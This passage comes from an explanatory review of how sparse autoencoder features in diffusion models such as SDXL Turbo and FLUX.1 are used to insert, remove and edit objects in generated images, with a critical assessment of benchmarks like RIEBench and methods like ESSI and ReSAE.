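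The paper also tests whether the features' labels predict their effects. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, wrote a caption for each sampled feature in down.2.1 based on the images in which it was most active. The researchers then switched the feature on by itself, with an empty prompt and the block's other features off. They compared the new images with the caption using CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. The new images scored 0.19, nearly as high as images in which the feature was naturally active (0.21), while random images scored 0.12. GPT-4o wrote the captions without access to the new images, so the test links a label to a causal effect, though only for insertion.

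The examples of removal are less direct. To "turn off" a feature, the researchers often multiply its strength by minus five instead of setting it to zero, as ablation would. If the tents in a party scene disappear, then changing the feature this way can evidently remove them. Their disappearance is weaker evidence that drawing the tents depends on the feature, because the edit may push later layers outside their normal range.

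The SAEs were trained on one-step pictures, but their features also work in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL, a different model that takes 20 or more steps. Editing at every step changes the picture most, while starting later preserves more of it. Features in up.0.1 begin to take effect later than those in down.2.1.

SDXL adds a complication called *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the network runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

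ε = ε₀ + w(ε_p − ε₀)

Here ε_p is the output with the prompt, ε₀ the output without it, and w the strength of the guidance. Suppose a feature shifts the output of either run by δ. Adding it to both runs shifts the result by only δ, because the shift cancels out of the difference. Adding it only to the run with the prompt shifts the result by wδ, and also subtracting it from the other run shifts it by (2w − 1)δ. With w = 7.5, the setting Yeung and colleagues used, the three shifts are δ, 7.5δ and 14δ. These figures are approximate because the network isn't linear, but they fit what Surkov and colleagues saw. A tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when they added it to both runs, even at double strength. Adding it only to the run with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it from the other run worked best.

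### Do features work better than units?

To compare features with units, Surkov and colleagues built a test called RIEBench. It has 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig with the same big eyes. For each pair, the program does the following:

1. Generate a picture from each prompt, starting from the same random noise.
2. Mark the bunny and the pig with a segmentation network that takes the name of an object as input.
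3. Rank the features by how much larger a share of the total activation they have in the pig than in the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny again, adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features.

The researchers did the same with the 51,200 units in each block's inner layers. A third method, *steering*, added everything each block had computed for the pig and subtracted everything it had computed for the bunny, without using features or units.

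A good edit should match the new prompt closely, as measured by CLIP, and differ little from the original picture, as measured by LPIPS. In eight of the nine kinds of edit, features gave a better match than units or steering for the same amount of change. They were better at adding objects and at changing colour, material, pose and style. This evidence from intervention supports the idea that single units aren't the best thing to switch.

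The advantage over steering is less impressive. Surkov and colleagues call this simple method "highly effective", and as they transfer more features, their own edits approach it until the two add nearly the same numbers. The SAE helps mainly by letting a program transfer only part of the pig.

A better way of ranking features might widen the gap. The program ranks them by how active they are, which doesn't measure how much they affect the image. For example, the program rarely chose features from down.2.1, although those had some of the strongest effects when people used them in SAEPaint. Ranking units by IoU had the same weakness in GANs.

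### The laptop that moves

Deleting objects worked less reliably than the other edits. In one example, the original picture shows a lion at a table with a laptop. The program subtracted laptop features from the laptop's region and added background features there, but the laptop reappeared somewhere else. The researchers describe this as a frequent failure.

The prompt is a likely reason. It still contained the word "laptop". The program edited only four of the 11 blocks that receive the prompt, and only inside the laptop's original outline, so the network could still draw a laptop a little to the left. GANPaint doesn't have this problem, because the church generator has no prompt that names a tree.

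One could check this by repeating the edit in three ways: over the whole grid, in all 11 blocks, and with "laptop" left out of the prompt. If the laptop was absent from the image only in the third case, the prompt would be the main obstacle.

CLIP similarity is also a poor way to score deletion. The new prompt describes a lion at a table and doesn't mention a laptop, so a picture that still has one matches it quite well. The score may therefore barely change when the laptop is removed. Counting laptops with the segmentation network would be better.

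### Removing and inserting the same twenty objects

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, measured whether objects disappear. He used the SAEs from Surkov and colleagues on SDXL Turbo and tested the same features for both removal and insertion, as the ACE does for units. The test covers 20 kinds of object, including horses, birds and sandwiches.

ESSI, Baker's method for choosing the features, ranks them by how much more active they are on the object than on other objects. It then looks for the shortest list, of at most 64 features, that lets a simple classifier tell the object from its surroundings almost as well as it could using all the features.

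To test removal, Baker generated 1,000 pictures, 50 of each object in different styles, and regenerated all of them with one object's features turned down. He then used a classifier to check whether that object was gone and whether the other objects were still recognisable. To test insertion, he added one object's features inside the outline of a different object. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's output for the new object divided by the average change for the other 19.

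The table compares ESSI with three other ways of choosing features. The first column uses a strength set automatically by the program, and the other columns use one chosen by trying several values.

| | Object gone, automatic strength | Object gone, tuned strength | Other objects still recognised | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 72% | 94% | 98% | 2.5 |
| ESSI | 68% | 83% | 99.5% | 2.6 |
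| Adaptive thresholding | 67% | 69% | 99.6% | 2.5 |
| CASL | 46% | 25% | 74% | 0.6 |

SAeUron, an earlier method, is clearly the best at removal. ESSI comes second but scores slightly higher on insertion. CASL does badly on both tasks, but it was developed on a different model and tested on faces, so this result is weak evidence of how it performs in that setting.

The removal figures are high, but they measure less than they seem to:

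- The object counts as gone when the classifier no longer recognises it. It may have turned into a different object or a shapeless patch.
- The side effects in the table come from pictures of *other* objects, where the features are mostly inactive. No score shows what happened to the rest of the picture from which the horse disappeared.
- The edit goes beyond switching off. Baker multiplies each feature's value by its average activation and a number γ, so γ = 0 would be ablation. The tuned values of γ for the first three methods run from −1 to −30, which reverses the features.

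The third point can make a large difference. If a feature has a value of 4 and an average of 0.5, setting γ = −10 changes the value to −10 × 0.5 × 4 = −20. The result shows that features can suppress an object, but it doesn't show how much of the object would remain if those features were set to zero.

The insertion score is even harder to interpret. A score of 2.6 means the classifier's output for the new object changed more than its outputs for other objects, but the score uses absolute changes, so a decrease would also count. Baker doesn't report how many pictures the object appeared in. All experiments used a single random seed.

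Baker emphasises that ESSI needs about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron, which is true when the strength is set automatically. The version of ESSI in the last three columns uses a tuned strength. Tuning takes far more computation than choosing the features, so this version needs about an eighth as much computation as SAeUron.

### Painting with blends of features

In 2025, Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, released a public painting tool called Paint With Ember. According to Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, the tool uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 10,240 features in SDXL Turbo's down.2.1 block. A user can paint an object onto a 16×16 grid, erase it or drag it elsewhere.

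A single feature is often too narrow for this. The SAE has separate features for cats' eyes, close-ups of cats' faces and the fur around a face, but none for a whole cat's head. The tool therefore groups the features active in a picture into a few *factors*, usually three to eight. It does this with non-negative matrix factorization, which Besserve and colleagues used to group channels in GANs. Painting sets a factor's strength at the chosen positions, and erasing sets it to zero. In Goodfire's example, painting with the "cat head" factor produces a cat's head, while painting with only its strongest feature produces a strange creature.

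GANPaint also switches units in groups, but it uses a fixed list of units for each object, while Paint With Ember works out the blend from a particular picture.

Features adapt to their surroundings, as inserted doors do. For example, a feature for hands held to the face in distress puts a monkey's paws on its cheeks and gives a Minecraft figure block-shaped arms. But the painted features can conflict with the prompt. Goodfire found the results unintuitive, so it limited the prompt to describing the style. The company gives examples but no success rates, which shows that such edits are possible but not how often they work.

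A user still has to find the right feature among thousands. *D-Scope* (2026) compares a text query with the image patches in which each feature is most active, then picks one feature to turn up. The query "rose" selects a single direction, which stays the same at every steering strength. Because the choice relies on patches with high activity, it could miss what a feature does when it is less active. Turning up the chosen feature tests its causal effect on the image.

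### A larger model with more obstacles

FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters and uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained SAEs on several of the model's layers. At first, more than 99 per cent of the features were never active, because most of the variation in the activations lay along a few directions. Rescaling the activations to even out this variation reduced the share of inactive features to below 30 per cent.

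To compare features with units, the researchers had an AI model describe what the images activating each one had in common, then judge whether individual images matched the description. Features generally scored higher, though a few units scored extremely well. The test assessed only these descriptions and did not involve editing images.

The edits had three limitations. A feature usually worked only when the prompt already suited it. For instance, an anime feature changed a picture made from the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with "A person". Editing at all seven steps caused visible faults, so the examples use only the first five. Turning features down could remove only small details and needed much more complex prompts than adding did.

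The first limitation resembles the failure to add doors to the sky. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates to what earlier layers have set up.

Repeating the edit in several layers may help. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on FLUX.1, and they add the chosen feature to the output of every layer from the 18th onwards. They report high-quality results, but neither group counts successes and failures on this model, so it isn't clear how much the repetition helps.

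### At which step does a feature act?

A diffusion model's activations at one step largely carry over to the next, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't easily show when something new appears in the image. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) addressed this by training a separate SAE for each step, but then the features at different steps have no built-in connection.

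Yeung and colleagues instead remove whatever a linear formula can predict from the previous recorded step:

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the list of activations at step i, and r_i is the new part. Suppose a unit's values at three steps are 2, 4 and 9, and the formula predicts that the value will double each time. The predictions for the second and third steps are 4 and 8, so the new parts are 0 and 1, and something must have entered at the third step. A single SAE then learns from the first activations and all the new parts together. The researchers call it ReSAE.

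The test used the pictures in which the prompt had been changed at a known point. There were four possible points, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Using the five features that changed most, ReSAE identified the right point in 60 per cent of cases, while an SAE trained on the raw activations did so in 25 per cent.

This is a strong result about timing, but it doesn't show that the features cause anything, because the researchers changed the prompt and then read the features. They say the features' causal role is still an open question.

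A separate experiment used the features to edit the pictures, with the 296 prompt pairs from RIEBench, and compared methods at the same amount of visible change. The table shows how much closer the picture came to the new prompt, measured by CLIP, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Method | At an LPIPS of 0.15 | At an LPIPS of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.184 (0.058 to 0.304) | 0.337 (0.195 to 0.489) |
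| SAE from the first step, reused at every step | 0.135 (0.010 to 0.252) | 0.251 (0.076 to 0.413) |
| No SAE | 0.139 (0.018 to 0.259) | 0.319 (0.157 to 0.486) |

The last method adds the difference between the average activations of the two objects. It did about as well as the SAEs, and the intervals overlap so much that the test can't rank the three methods. The test also doesn't reproduce the advantage over steering that Surkov and colleagues found with the same prompts.

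Two differences may explain this. Yeung and colleagues edited only the middle block of the U-Net, where features had the weakest effects in SDXL Turbo. They also transferred the full difference between the two codes instead of selecting the most important features, which makes an SAE edit more like plain steering. A fair repeat would edit several blocks and select features, but for now the evidence that using an SAE improves object editing comes mainly from one study.

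Other work studies timing without making edits. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) uses SAEs and small classifiers to study what information each layer and step contains, not how the model uses it. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* addresses the same problem of many steps by rebuilding the model so that the compressed image has channels for chosen concepts. This may make control easier, but it can't show how an existing model works.

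### Is it better than changing the prompt?

Some methods edit the encoded prompt and leave the image network unchanged. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) trains an SAE on the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder to stop the model from drawing particular people. Training takes about two hours, and the same SAE is used for all eight people in the study. The edit acts on the 77 positions in the encoded text, which correspond to pieces of words rather than places in the picture.

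*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) gives each concept its own section of the code, so a program can swap one concept for another. In its example, a woman's brown hair becomes blond while the written prompt stays the same. The paper says removing and inserting concepts should also be possible "in principle" but doesn't demonstrate either.

Editing the encoded prompt could solve the laptop problem, because every block would receive the altered text at every step. But it can't remove one laptop and keep another, and it may not remove objects the image network adds by itself, such as a keyboard on an office desk. It also reveals less about how the picture forms. Shabalin and colleagues point out that an SAE in the text encoder is less likely to find the concepts the image network uses.

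For many edits, rewriting the prompt is even easier, but neither RIEBench nor the test by Yeung and colleagues compares against it. It would be hard to beat on RIEBench, because Surkov and colleagues kept only prompt pairs for which SDXL Turbo had drawn both versions properly, so the new prompt already produced the desired object in every case. Switching features could do better only by preserving more of the original picture.

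One figure in their paper allows a rough comparison between prompting and switching features on. When the researchers used a feature's caption as the prompt, the picture scored 0.25 against that caption, compared with 0.19 when they switched the feature on with an empty prompt. Prompting with the caption therefore produced the described content more faithfully, which is unsurprising because the score compares a picture with words, but it gave no control over where that content appeared.

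The 43 deletion pairs in RIEBench would be a good test of whether switching features removes objects better than editing the prompt. For each pair, one could subtract the object's features or delete its name from the prompt, either from the start or after a few denoising steps, always with the same initial noise. A segmentation network could then check the whole picture for the object, and LPIPS could measure the change outside its original outline. If deleting the name partway removed the object as often and preserved the rest of the picture as well, there would be little practical reason to remove objects by switching features. Features would still be useful where words are too imprecise, for instance to give one of two cats a tiger's coat.
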